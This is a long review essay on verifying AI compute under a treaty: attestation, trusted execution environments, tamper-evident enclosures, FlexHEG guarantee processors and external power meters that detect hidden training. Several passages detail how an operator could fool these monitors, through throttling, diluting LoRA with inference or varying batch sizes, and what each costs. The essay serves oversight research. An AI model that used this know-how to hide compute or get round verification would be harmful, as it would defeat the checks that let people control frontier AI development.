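A hash identifies software but doesn't describe what the software does. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone turn the same source code into an identical program. Reproducible builds are hard for AI companies, whose inference software is complex and often secret. Trusted Computing Group suggests publishing deployed programs and listing them in a log that nobody can edit undetected. Such a log doesn't ensure that anyone examines a program, but an operator who deploys a malicious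 one can't hide it afterwards.

The measurement may also omit settings supplied when a program starts, which would let the operator change the program's behaviour without changing its hash. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's system for private AI. The measurement also describes the machine only at launch, so an attacker who later takes over the operating system can alter programs without changing the launch record.

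Even if every report is correct, an operator could hide other work on the same hardware. Cloud computers run several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and an attestation usually covers only one of them. An operator could run approved inference in one virtual machine and hidden training in another. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and uses 1 per cent of this capacity for hidden work. Gloria Z roughly calculates that this work would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days. The verifier needs an account of everything a chip does, which present attestation was not built to give.

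Finally, the manufacturer has to be honest. Anyone who obtains the keys it uses to certify chips can produce valid reports for machines that don't exist. Cloud customers are somewhat reassured that the chip's maker and the cloud company are different firms, which makes collusion less likely. But Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. In a treaty between states, the manufacturer may be subject to the laws of the state being inspected.

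Attestation can also fail on machines that no one has tampered with. A large AI cluster needs almost all its parts to work, so a faulty check could idle very expensive equipment. If such faults are common, operators will press verifiers to excuse failed checks, and a real violation could then be excused as a fault. Trusted Computing Group therefore treats reliable attestation as a condition for enforcement.

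### Trusted execution environments and hostile owners

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program after it has started. The hardware separates the program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and encrypts its data before sending it to main memory. Early versions protected a single application, but newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can use ordinary software. NVIDIA's H100 extends this protection to the GPU, which has its own attestation and an encrypted link to the main processor.

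A verifier could run the monitoring program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the operator cannot alter it. Or it could require the AI model itself to run inside the TEE, under approved software that logs the work and applies any safety rules. The auditor would check that software without needing to read users' conversations.

Gloria Z argues that this approach is promising because commercial demand already gives companies reasons to build a system that governments could extend. Companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to show customers that nobody at the company can read their AI requests. A customer's device checks the attestation before sending anything, and an auditor could make much the same check.

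Ansari, drawing on earlier research, reports that trusted execution environments (TEEs) on GPUs do not yet support work spread over several GPUs, although NVIDIA has suggested that its next generation would. This is an obstacle to verifying frontier training, which uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Ansari concludes that using TEEs to verify AI workloads still requires research and development.

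The deeper disagreement is over which attackers a TEE can keep out. Its designers mainly had in mind attackers who control the machine's software, and relied on locks, cameras and staff vetting to stop people in the building. Those measures can't be relied on to stop the datacentre's owner, who controls the locks and employs the staff. Research published by 2026 shows that attackers with physical access can break current TEEs, in some cases cheaply. Monfared and colleagues report that NVIDIA explicitly places advanced physical attacks outside the scope of its protection, so that protection can work as advertised without giving a treaty inspector readings they can trust.

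Monfared and colleagues take this record as a reason to look for signals that need no TEE. Gloria Z is more hopeful because she regards most known attacks as faults that engineers can fix, but she considers the manufacturers' control of the keys a harder problem. Her proposed remedies include open chip designs that outsiders can examine, keys divided among several parties, and chip identities derived from tiny physical differences, so that the manufacturer would not have to assign them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating selected computations on several kinds of trusted hardware, under physical monitoring, so that a flaw in one kind would not determine the result. Sealed enclosures could also make it harder to open the machine unnoticed.

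How much a trusted execution environment (TEE) helps depends on the operator. If a cloud company is honest and only its tenant is under suspicion, a TEE mainly protects the tenant's privacy, because the company can read the counters itself. If the operator is a state that owns the building and has influence over the manufacturer, the verifier should not accept a TEE's report without other evidence.

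### Measuring a GPU without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues consider several arrangements, from a trusted host with an untrusted GPU to the worst case, in which the operator may have modified both. In their method for the worst case, the verifier sends the GPU a task with a known answer and times the reply, instead of relying on the GPU's own readings. If hidden work is using the same part of the chip, the reply should come late.

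They adapted three kinds of puzzle for this purpose. The first, proof of work, has the GPU try random inputs until one produces a hash below a set value. The verifier can check the answer with a single hash, but the solving time varies widely because it depends on luck. The second, a verifiable delay function, gives steadier times. It is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed it up. The third multiplies large matrices and occupies the tensor cores, the circuits that do over 90 per cent of a language model's arithmetic.

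For proof of work, the paper derives how slow is too slow. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the lowest acceptable rate of solutions. The GPU passes if the total time for $n$ puzzles satisfies

$$S_n \le \frac{\chi^2_{2n,\,1-\alpha}}{2\lambda_{\min}} + n t_0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of wrongly failing a GPU that works at exactly the minimum rate, $t_0$ is the delay in the network, and $\chi^2$ is a value from a standard statistical table. Luck matters less as $n$ grows. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, the network delay is negligible, and a GPU that would just meet the minimum gives a quarter of its capacity to hidden work. Twenty puzzles would then expose it only about 39 per cent of the time, whereas 200 would do so about 99 per cent of the time.

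Because puzzles that run continuously use power and slow legitimate work, the researchers designed a fourth test that checks the GPU's memory at random moments. The verifier first fills part of the memory with random data. Later it sends a nonce, and the GPU must compute an answer that depends on both the nonce and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection.

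On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of test data, moving the data out of the GPU's memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which made the move easy to detect. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model alongside the test, part of the data no longer fitted in memory, and the answers became visibly slower. In a ten-minute trial, the test had almost no effect on power use or on the legitimate model's speed. However, the test takes up most of the GPU's memory by design, and an operator serving a large approved model would need that space. In this form, it suits chips that are supposed to be idle or to run only small models. Gloria Z describes a variant in which the challenge uses the approved model's own weights, which would waste no memory, but the verifier would need a way to check the answer without learning the weights.

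Competing work also affected the three puzzles. On an older T4 GPU, proof of work took longer beside a small language model and longer still beside a larger one. The matrix puzzle showed the same pattern on the H100. But all the competing models were doing inference, and the paper reports no test with a training run. The measurements show that something is using the chip, but not what. The paper also sets no thresholds for the memory test and gives no false-alarm or detection rates, so its results cannot be compared directly with those of Rahman and Tajdari.

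The method also assumes that the operator cannot have the puzzles solved elsewhere. The researchers made this harder by requiring fast access to a lot of memory and by using the small rounding differences between GPU models. These differences don't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, and the researchers accept that an operator might pass the task to an identical chip. A treaty verifier could not accept this so easily, because an operator with one undeclared H100 could use it to answer the challenges while the declared one trained. The test therefore constrains the operator only if the verifier also knows how many such chips the operator has.

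## Can monitoring hardware be built so that tampering is prevented or shows?

An operator who extracts a chip's secret key can sign any reading it likes. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a GPU might be able to extract its key, and a datacentre's owner has unrestricted physical access to the GPUs inside.

Tamper-resistant hardware makes tampering slow and expensive. One example is a monitoring circuit built into the accelerator (a GPU or similar AI chip), because altering it takes tools such as a focused ion beam. Tamper-evident hardware shows traces of tampering but doesn't prevent it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. Tamper-responsive hardware has sensors that detect an intrusion, and then erases its keys or disables itself. Some modules that banks use to store cryptographic keys work this way.

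Whether a verifier needs hardware that prevents tampering or hardware that reveals it depends on how much the operator minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that evidence of tampering is enough for verification, because a state that cheats in secret wants to avoid discovery. If an operator has altered a tenth of its devices, an inspector who examines 30 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming the examination reveals every alteration. Evidence does little against a state that openly abandons its treaty. To keep enforcing the rules, the hardware would have to disable itself before the state could remove the controls.

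### Certified enclosures and hot chips

The main standard for secure modules is FIPS 140, which the US government uses to certify devices that store keys and encrypt or sign data. It has four levels. Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show tampering. Level 3 adds circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover. At level 4, sensors must detect penetration from any direction, and the module must protect its keys even at abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers use to make chips malfunction.

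Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them. Researchers once extracted a key from an older IBM module, but they attacked its software rather than its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their defences work. Such secrecy is common in hardware security, and it means customers have to trust the vendor. The University of Cambridge's *TAMPER Laboratory* notes that vendors' claims of tamper resistance have often proved unjustified.

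One well-known sensor is a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its resistance or capacitance. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes another sensor, which sends a radio signal through the interior and raises an alarm if the received pattern differs greatly from a recorded one. That paper assumed that attackers could not predict how their tampering would change the pattern. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), disputes this because a determined attacker might practise on a copy or simulation of the interior.

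AI accelerators are also harder to enclose than cryptographic modules because they get much hotter. A single NVIDIA B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must let heat out without letting probes in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path to the chip, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that releases its heat at the enclosure wall.

Large enclosures are quicker to design, but technicians would have to open them more often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) uses Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a sealed server with eight GPUs would have a failure every eight or nine months, and a sealed rack of 72 would have one about every month. A restart fixes some failures, and spare GPUs could cover others, but technicians would still have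 to open the enclosure for some repairs.

A forum comment, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, argues that a well-guarded site could use weaker enclosures that staff can repair, as long as the guards notice any breach. This would work against thieves, but under a treaty the operator would probably employ the guards, so the verifier would need its own people or cameras.

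### The FlexHEG design

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a proposal to put a monitor in the same enclosure as the accelerator. The monitor could report on the accelerator's work or block work that breaks a rule. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design, and Petrie and Aarne later worked out more of the engineering.

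The secure enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a smaller processor. If its sensors detect tampering, the device erases the keys it uses to sign reports. The 2024 design would also disable the accelerator permanently, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes this optional. Each device could also send a regular "all OK" message, and the verifier would investigate any device that stopped sending it.

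The smaller chip is the guarantee processor. It could draw on the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, activity counters and power use, and an operator would have to falsify every source it used and make the false data agree. It would then sign a certificate that the work met the rule, without revealing the model. It could check the accelerator's arithmetic by repeating a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guarantee processor powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU.

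A guarantee processor beside the accelerator might receive false data from the parts between them. The interlock is meant to prevent this by occupying the only path through which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator, so the verifier needs to know less about the accelerator's internal workings. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data and shares the keys only with approved devices, which lets the guarantee processor determine which accelerators are working together.

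Encryption at these speeds is a considerable load. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations for each byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with other GPUs over its fast direct links, and can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. Encrypting that traffic would therefore take work equal to

$$\frac{900\times10^{9}\times75}{1.98\times10^{15}}\approx 3\%$$

of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11 per cent, but traffic to the wider network would take only 0.5 per cent. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour putting the interlock in the network card, which outside firms could modify or replace. The drawback is that data sent over the direct links between GPUs doesn't pass through that card.

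The interlocks could also count the operations behind a model, even when many accelerators contribute. Each interlock would send a list with a separate count for every accelerator involved, and the receiver would keep the higher of its own count and the incoming count for each one. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list would then show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. If the interlocks exchanged only running totals, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. For a million accelerators, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

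An operator might try to restart the count by bringing a partly trained model back in as new data. Petrie and Aarne propose admitting large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has vouched for it or has seen its hash some months earlier. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month delay, training a model that needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations would involve more than two years of waiting. The count still depends on how each interlock measures its accelerator's operations. If it infers them from power, for example, the ambiguity between energy and operations described earlier applies.

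Finally, the guarantee processor has to accept updates with new rules and security fixes, but an operator who could install its own software could turn off the monitoring. FlexHEG devices would therefore accept an update only if at least $k$ of $n$ named parties had signed it. Requiring every party to sign would let any one of them block an urgent fix, while requiring only a few signatures would let a small group impose rules on the rest.

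To stop operators from ignoring updates, the accelerator could refuse to work without a recent licence or update. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example. They also suggest that owners could always return to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on the number of connected chips, so that nobody could keep tightening the controls indefinitely. But if that fallback had a security flaw, the other parties could not fix it without the owners' cooperation.

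### What an inspector must check on site

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a key from small manufacturing differences that are very hard to copy. A monitoring device could derive its key from the electrical properties of a mesh in its enclosure wall. Breaking the wall changes those properties, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key it needs to sign reports. A PUF needs no battery, but measuring it can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop an attack in progress. An attacker might also read the key from the device's circuits while it is in use.

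On site, the inspector would send the device a fresh random number for it to sign, then check the signature using the public key recorded when the enclosure was sealed. The operator might relay the number to a genuine device elsewhere, so the inspector also has to control the connection and confirm that the responding device is the one that encloses the accelerator.

Tee and Happel tested a related way to identify GPUs, by their individual characteristics and without relying on stored keys. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs in small-scale tests. Such tests can't show how often the method would mistake one GPU for another among hundreds of thousands, or whether an owner could imitate another GPU's characteristics.

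Seals on an accelerator's enclosure need the same checks as seals on nuclear containers, and the inspector must also examine the openings for cables and cooling. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently defeated, but they doubt that an operator could defeat the seals on a large share of a datacentre's accelerators unnoticed.

Cameras can record what happens between inspections. Datacentres already have many, but the operator owns them. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access, combined with verifiable records of who entered and attestation from the chips. The inspector would check each camera's housing, position and clock, look for gaps in the signed images, and compare the recordings with the entry log. A camera can show that a technician replaced a part, but not what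 is inside the new part.

### From design to disposal

An enclosure cannot protect a device from tampering that happens before it is sealed. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examine threats from chip design through manufacturing and conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. According to *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), an attacker can add a hidden malicious circuit without the original designer's knowledge. Attackers also have opportunities to tamper with the chip after it leaves the factory.

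| Stage | Who could alter the device, and how | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer or a supplier of circuit designs adds a hidden flaw | Published designs and independent review |
| Manufacture | The factory changes the circuit or registers false keys | Observers from several parties, sampled chips, separately kept lists of keys |
| Shipping | A carrier or state opens or replaces the device | Seals applied at the factory, identity checks on arrival |
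| Installation | The operator or a contractor leaves a connection that bypasses the monitor | The verifier's staff attend and inspect the wiring |
| Repair | A technician replaces a sound part with an altered one | Supervised opening, new seals, an account of every part removed |
| Disposal | The operator reports a device lost and keeps using it, or extracts its keys | Cancelled keys, witnessed destruction |

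Only a few firms would need watching at the manufacturing stage. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a campaign's draft treaty, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that probably only two or three factories can run the process behind most AI chips. This concentration makes inspection easier, but also means one compromised factory could affect most of the world's devices. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the leading firms are mostly in countries allied with the United States, so a rival state would have particular reason to worry about a compromised factory.

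### New chips or additions to old ones

Verifiers could wait for accelerators with built-in monitoring, put enclosures around existing ones, or attach external instruments. Built-in monitoring is the hardest to remove. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, unmonitored chips would remain in frontier use until sometime between 2029 and 2033.

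| Approach | Lead time | Cost | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years until they displace older chips | $50–100 million to design a leading-edge chip and about $100 million to manufacture it | The chip's designer and factory |
| Tamper-evident enclosures for existing chips | 1–3 years | 2–10 person-years of development, plus the enclosures | The enclosure's maker, its installers and the chip's earlier custody |
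| External or replaceable devices | 2–4 years for a retrofitted FlexHEG if integration is easy; probably less for a simple meter | $10–100 million to develop a full FlexHEG | The device, and the absence of any path around it |

The chip costs come from CST, a council that advises the UK government on science, and the other estimates come from Petrie and Aarne. Chip companies already pay to design new generations of chips, so adding a monitor to a new generation should cost much less than designing a chip from scratch. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that FlexHEG could add 1 or 2 per cent to the total cost of a datacentre and still be acceptable in typical cases, or 5 per cent if regulations require the hardware.

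Built-in designs differ in whether they spread protection across many components or concentrate it in one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting many redundant security blocks on the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them. Ansari notes that this leaves each block exposed on the chip's surface, whereas FlexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure.

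External devices can monitor accelerators that are already in use. A simple example is the coil that Gargiulo and Kulp used to measure a GPU's supply current. But the operator may be able to route power or data around such devices. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that network taps, for instance, must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

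Companies may pay for some of the development themselves to protect their models from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks and for accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack. But it treats the datacentre's operator as the defender, so a treaty verifier would need to change who holds the keys and who may open the racks.

### Prototypes so far

There is little public evidence that these protections work on AI hardware. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a FlexHEG prototype that would cost less than $5,000 per unit, but they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The Hardware AI Governance Lab (HAIGL) at Oxford expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow.

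*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* cites Happel (2026) on securing AI hardware against physical tampering, but that reference is the website of a company, TamperSec, not a study. In a job advertisement for TamperSec on LessWrong, jonathan h claims that its enclosure prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. Such a strong claim needs published tests to support it, and there appears to be no public report of an independent team trying to break into a sealed, working AI accelerator.

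In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, the hardware developer Mehmet (2025) tested the most drastic tamper response, destroying the chip with small explosives, in eight trials. Four trials destroyed the chip. In the others, it came loose, stayed intact or suffered no clear damage. The arrangement varied between trials, so the results don't give a failure rate for any one design, and no trial included a tamper sensor. Licensed specialists handled the explosives, and a product would still need a container that protects technicians from an accidental explosion. Mehmet considers the method suitable for immediate deployment, which seems premature.

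### Would a rival state trust the chip?

Even if the engineering succeeds, a state may refuse monitoring hardware that a rival made. The rival could have hidden a flaw that lets its own accelerators escape the rules, or a way to spy on other states' accelerators and shut them down. Petrie and Aarne take both dangers seriously, and accept that a state involved in the design might, for example, make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular laser attack, and that such flaws could be very hard to rule out.

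The first proposed response is to publish the design of FlexHEG's guarantee processor and its software. Because this processor is separate from the accelerator and much simpler, publishing its design need not reveal the accelerator's trade secrets. But publication would also help attackers, and the best certified enclosures now rely partly on secrecy. FlexHEG would need an enclosure that remains secure even when attackers know how it works.

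To check that the factory followed a published design, the parties could compare scans of randomly chosen chips with the design, but this, like other random checks, may miss a subtle flaw present in every chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure may make alterations easier to find, and a factory can't easily sabotage a circuit whose final layout it doesn't know.

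States could also share the manufacturing. Observers from each side could watch production and keep their own lists of device keys, which outsiders could compare. Or each device could contain three guarantee processors from different makers and follow the majority, so that one compromised processor would be outvoted. This works only if no state influences two of the makers, and two rival blocs may struggle to agree on a neutral third. With two processors that must agree, neither side could approve forbidden work alone, but either could stop the accelerator by withholding its approval. For network traffic, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes letting each side check the other's equipment, so that no processor has to be trusted by both.

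## Can a power meter owned by the verifier detect hidden training?

A verifier who cannot trust the hardware inside an enclosure can measure the chips' power draw from outside. The operator's software can forge a chip's own power readings, but it can't change what a coil around the supply cable measures without changing the current. If the verifier owns the meter, seals it and controls its data, the operator can alter the readings only by changing the work that the chips do or the equipment between the chips and the meter. Either change takes resources, and the value of an external meter depends largely on how much it takes.

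Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a verifier using an external probe needs physical access to the machines, and probably a continuous presence on site. The probe also supplies only one kind of reading, whereas Rahman and Tajdari had nine counters. But it can take readings far faster than the chip's own counters. Two studies from autumn 2026 tried opposite designs, one with a very fast probe on a single GPU and the other with a slow meter on a whole datacentre.

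### A fast probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their coil around the auxiliary power cables of one NVIDIA H200. The coil responds only to changes in current, and as Kimpson notes of a similar set-up, it measures current rather than power. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 covered inference and three kinds of training, using seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and idling.

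Software reduced each recording to 30 features, none of which depended on the signal's absolute strength. Most described how the signal's power was spread across frequencies. One random forest predicted whether the GPU was doing AI work, and a second predicted whether that work was training or inference. On models that were not in its training data, the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for labelling every recording as training.

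Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update. Memory speed limits this stage more than arithmetic speed does, so the current briefly becomes quieter and its mix of frequencies changes. Very fast sampling mattered little. Accuracy was still 95 per cent when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second.

They then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four classes of disguise on all seventeen models. The table gives the share of these recordings that the classifier recognised as training. The detection ranges are 95 per cent intervals that reflect differences between the models, and the last column covers the four models on which they measured the cost.

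| Class of disguise | Classifier trained on ordinary work only | Also trained on the other three disguises | Trained on all four, tested on new models | Loss of training throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
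| The same, with an extra detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

Diluted LoRA, the light form of training, was the hardest to detect, as it was with the telemetry classifier. The optimizer update took up only about 1 per cent of each recording, too little to shift features computed over the full five seconds. The researchers therefore added a rule that searches for the update directly, as a short, deep dip in the current with mostly low frequencies. In a typical recording of diluted LoRA, the current dipped 68 per cent below its median, well past the rule's threshold.

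The result with the extra rule deserves some caution. The researchers set its threshold to raise no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but when they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added some false alarms. They also designed the rule after learning which disguise worked best. An operator would respond by trying to hide the dip, and nobody has yet published a test of that.

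The disguises slowed training. A 28 per cent loss of throughput makes a run take 39 per cent longer, and a 69 per cent loss makes it take more than three times as long. These figures compare each disguise with ordinary full training. LoRA normally runs much faster than full training, so an operator who wanted to use LoRA anyway would lose more throughput than the table shows.

These results all come from one GPU. The study's "inference" consisted only of reading prompts, without generating any text. Reading a prompt resembles the forward pass of training, so this is a demanding comparison, but a datacentre that serves users also spends much of its time generating answers. Each recording contained a single kind of work, and every ordinary training recording included at least one complete optimizer update. In a large cluster, a monitor would encounter training steps longer than five seconds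 and mixtures of different kinds of work.

### The rhythm of a whole datacentre

Fitting a coil to every GPU in a large datacentre would take a lot of work. In their facility study, Kimpson and colleagues expect that a practical meter would instead measure a rack or a whole building. A meter at that level can't pick out a single GPU's optimizer update from the total, but it can still detect the GPUs' shared cycle of calculation and exchange.

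A single GPU hardly shows this cycle, because it has no others to wait for. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the cycle changed the draw by only a few watts. In a large cluster, the swings can reach tens of megawatts. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports measurements of a large training job whose power swung mostly at 0.2 to 3 hertz (cycles per second).

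Some evidence suggests that a meter outside the datacentre can detect such rhythms. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of measurements on the grid of Dominion, a utility in Virginia. The measurements contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz that engineers first mistook for a stability problem and later traced to datacentre workloads. But one known rhythm doesn't show how often a verifier could recognise training from power measurements alone.

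To estimate that, Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate a datacentre, because companies keep their facility measurements private. They started from a model of training power that Ko and Zhu built to study grid stability in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Each simulated run cycles at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, calculates for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and draws about 30 per cent less power during the exchange. One large run gets 90 per cent of the power for AI work, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest.

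In the honest version of the datacentre, inference replaces the large run. Inference power also fluctuates a lot, but without a steady rhythm, because requests arrive irregularly and the requests being processed together change at every step. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own, which they have not checked against measurements.

They also let the training frequency vary. All the GPUs in a run wait for the slowest one, so an overheating card or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. A detector that expects a fixed frequency will then miss the run.

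### Following a frequency that wanders

Their detector begins with a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Software cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart. It then compares each frequency with the others in the same frame:

$$L_{kj} = \ln \frac{S_{kj}}{\tilde{S}_j}.$$

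Here $S_{kj}$ is the power at frequency $k$ in frame $j$, and $\tilde{S}_j$ is the median power over all 23 frequencies in that frame. The contrast $L$ is 0 for a frequency with the median power and 2 for one with 7.4 times the median. A slow rise in the whole building's power hardly changes the contrasts.

The detector next looks for the best path across the map, choosing one frequency in each frame. A path gains the contrast of every point it passes through and pays a penalty whenever it changes frequency. For $N$ frames, the score of the best path is

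$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_0,\dots,k_{N-1}}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} L_{k_j j} - \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right].$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is 1 for each step of 0.0625 Hz. Suppose training produces a line with a contrast of 2 in all 36 frames, and the line moves up by one step halfway through. A path that follows the line gains 72, loses 1 to the penalty and scores 71/36, or 1.97. A path that stays at the old frequency gains about 36 and scores about 1.

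Inference can also produce a contrast of 2 somewhere in each frame, but usually at a frequency unrelated to the peak in the previous frame. A path that jumped five steps to reach the next peak would gain 2 for the contrast and lose 5 for the jump. The best path through one simulated inference recording scored 0.73. The detector reports training when the score passes about 0.91, a threshold that gives false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows.

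There are about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths, far too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one by keeping only the best path to each of the 23 frequencies in each frame. It can safely drop a worse path to the same point, because both paths have the same choices from then on. Engineers developed this method of frequency tracking for sonar, and physicists later used it to search for gravitational waves.

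When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker found all 200 simulated runs if the typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96 per cent if it was 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of the runs with no drift, but only 59 per cent at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23 per cent at 0.4 Hz.

### The minimum meter

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary instruments are fast enough. Cheerla notes that the synchronised recorders on the grid report 30 or 60 times a second. But the figures utilities use for scheduling are too coarse, since they cover intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues.

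| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

If $f$ is the frequency of a rhythm and $\tau$ the averaging time, the share of the swing that remains is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\right|.$$

Averaging a 1 Hz rhythm over half a second leaves 64 per cent of its swing, and averaging it over a full second removes the swing.

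A meter must sample a rhythm more than twice per cycle to show its true frequency. With two readings a second, a rhythm of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz. The tracker can still find it there, since it only has to detect that a rhythm exists. However, some meters filter out frequencies that are too fast for them to sample properly, which would remove the 1.3 Hz rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter with a sharp filter of this kind needs about 3.4 readings a second, though a cautious verifier would ask for ten.

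Even a good meter can't detect power swings that other equipment smooths out before they reach it. When the simulated power equipment removed at least 90 per cent of the swing at around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45 and 63 per cent. The operator chooses this equipment even if the verifier chooses the meter, and large batteries could smooth the load much more thoroughly.

### What it costs to hide the rhythm

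Kimpson and colleagues next simulated operators who knew the detector, its threshold and the meter's specifications, as a state under a treaty probably would. The researchers tried eight classes of disguise at 46 settings in all, and measured the throughput loss for four of them on a real A100.

In 43 of the 46 settings, the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of the windows. Adding irregular pauses between training steps hid at most 24 per cent, and training then took 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work in each step was the only class of disguise that hid more than half of the windows. At its most extreme setting, it hid 55 per cent with no measurable loss of throughput.

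The operator still pays for it, because the model learns less from the same amount of computation. Training works through its data in batches and adjusts the model after each one. Bigger batches give better adjustments, but with diminishing returns. In a standard approximation, one adjustment based on a batch of size $B$ achieves a fraction

$$h(B) = \frac{B}{B+B_{\text{noise}}}$$

of the progress that an adjustment based on all the data would achieve. $B_{\text{noise}}$ depends on the model and the data. In the researchers' small training runs it was equal to about 14 of the small groups of examples that make up a batch. A batch of 8 groups then achieves 36 per cent of the possible progress, and a batch of 64 achieves 82 per cent. Eight times the computation therefore brings only about 2.3 times the progress, so a disguise that makes some batches very large wastes much of the work in them.

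To measure the wasted computation, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary training would have needed about 109 million tokens to match the result reached under the disguise that hid 55 per cent of windows, so this disguise took 267 per cent more computation. A second version of the same disguise hid 73 per cent of windows and took 93 per cent more computation than ordinary training.

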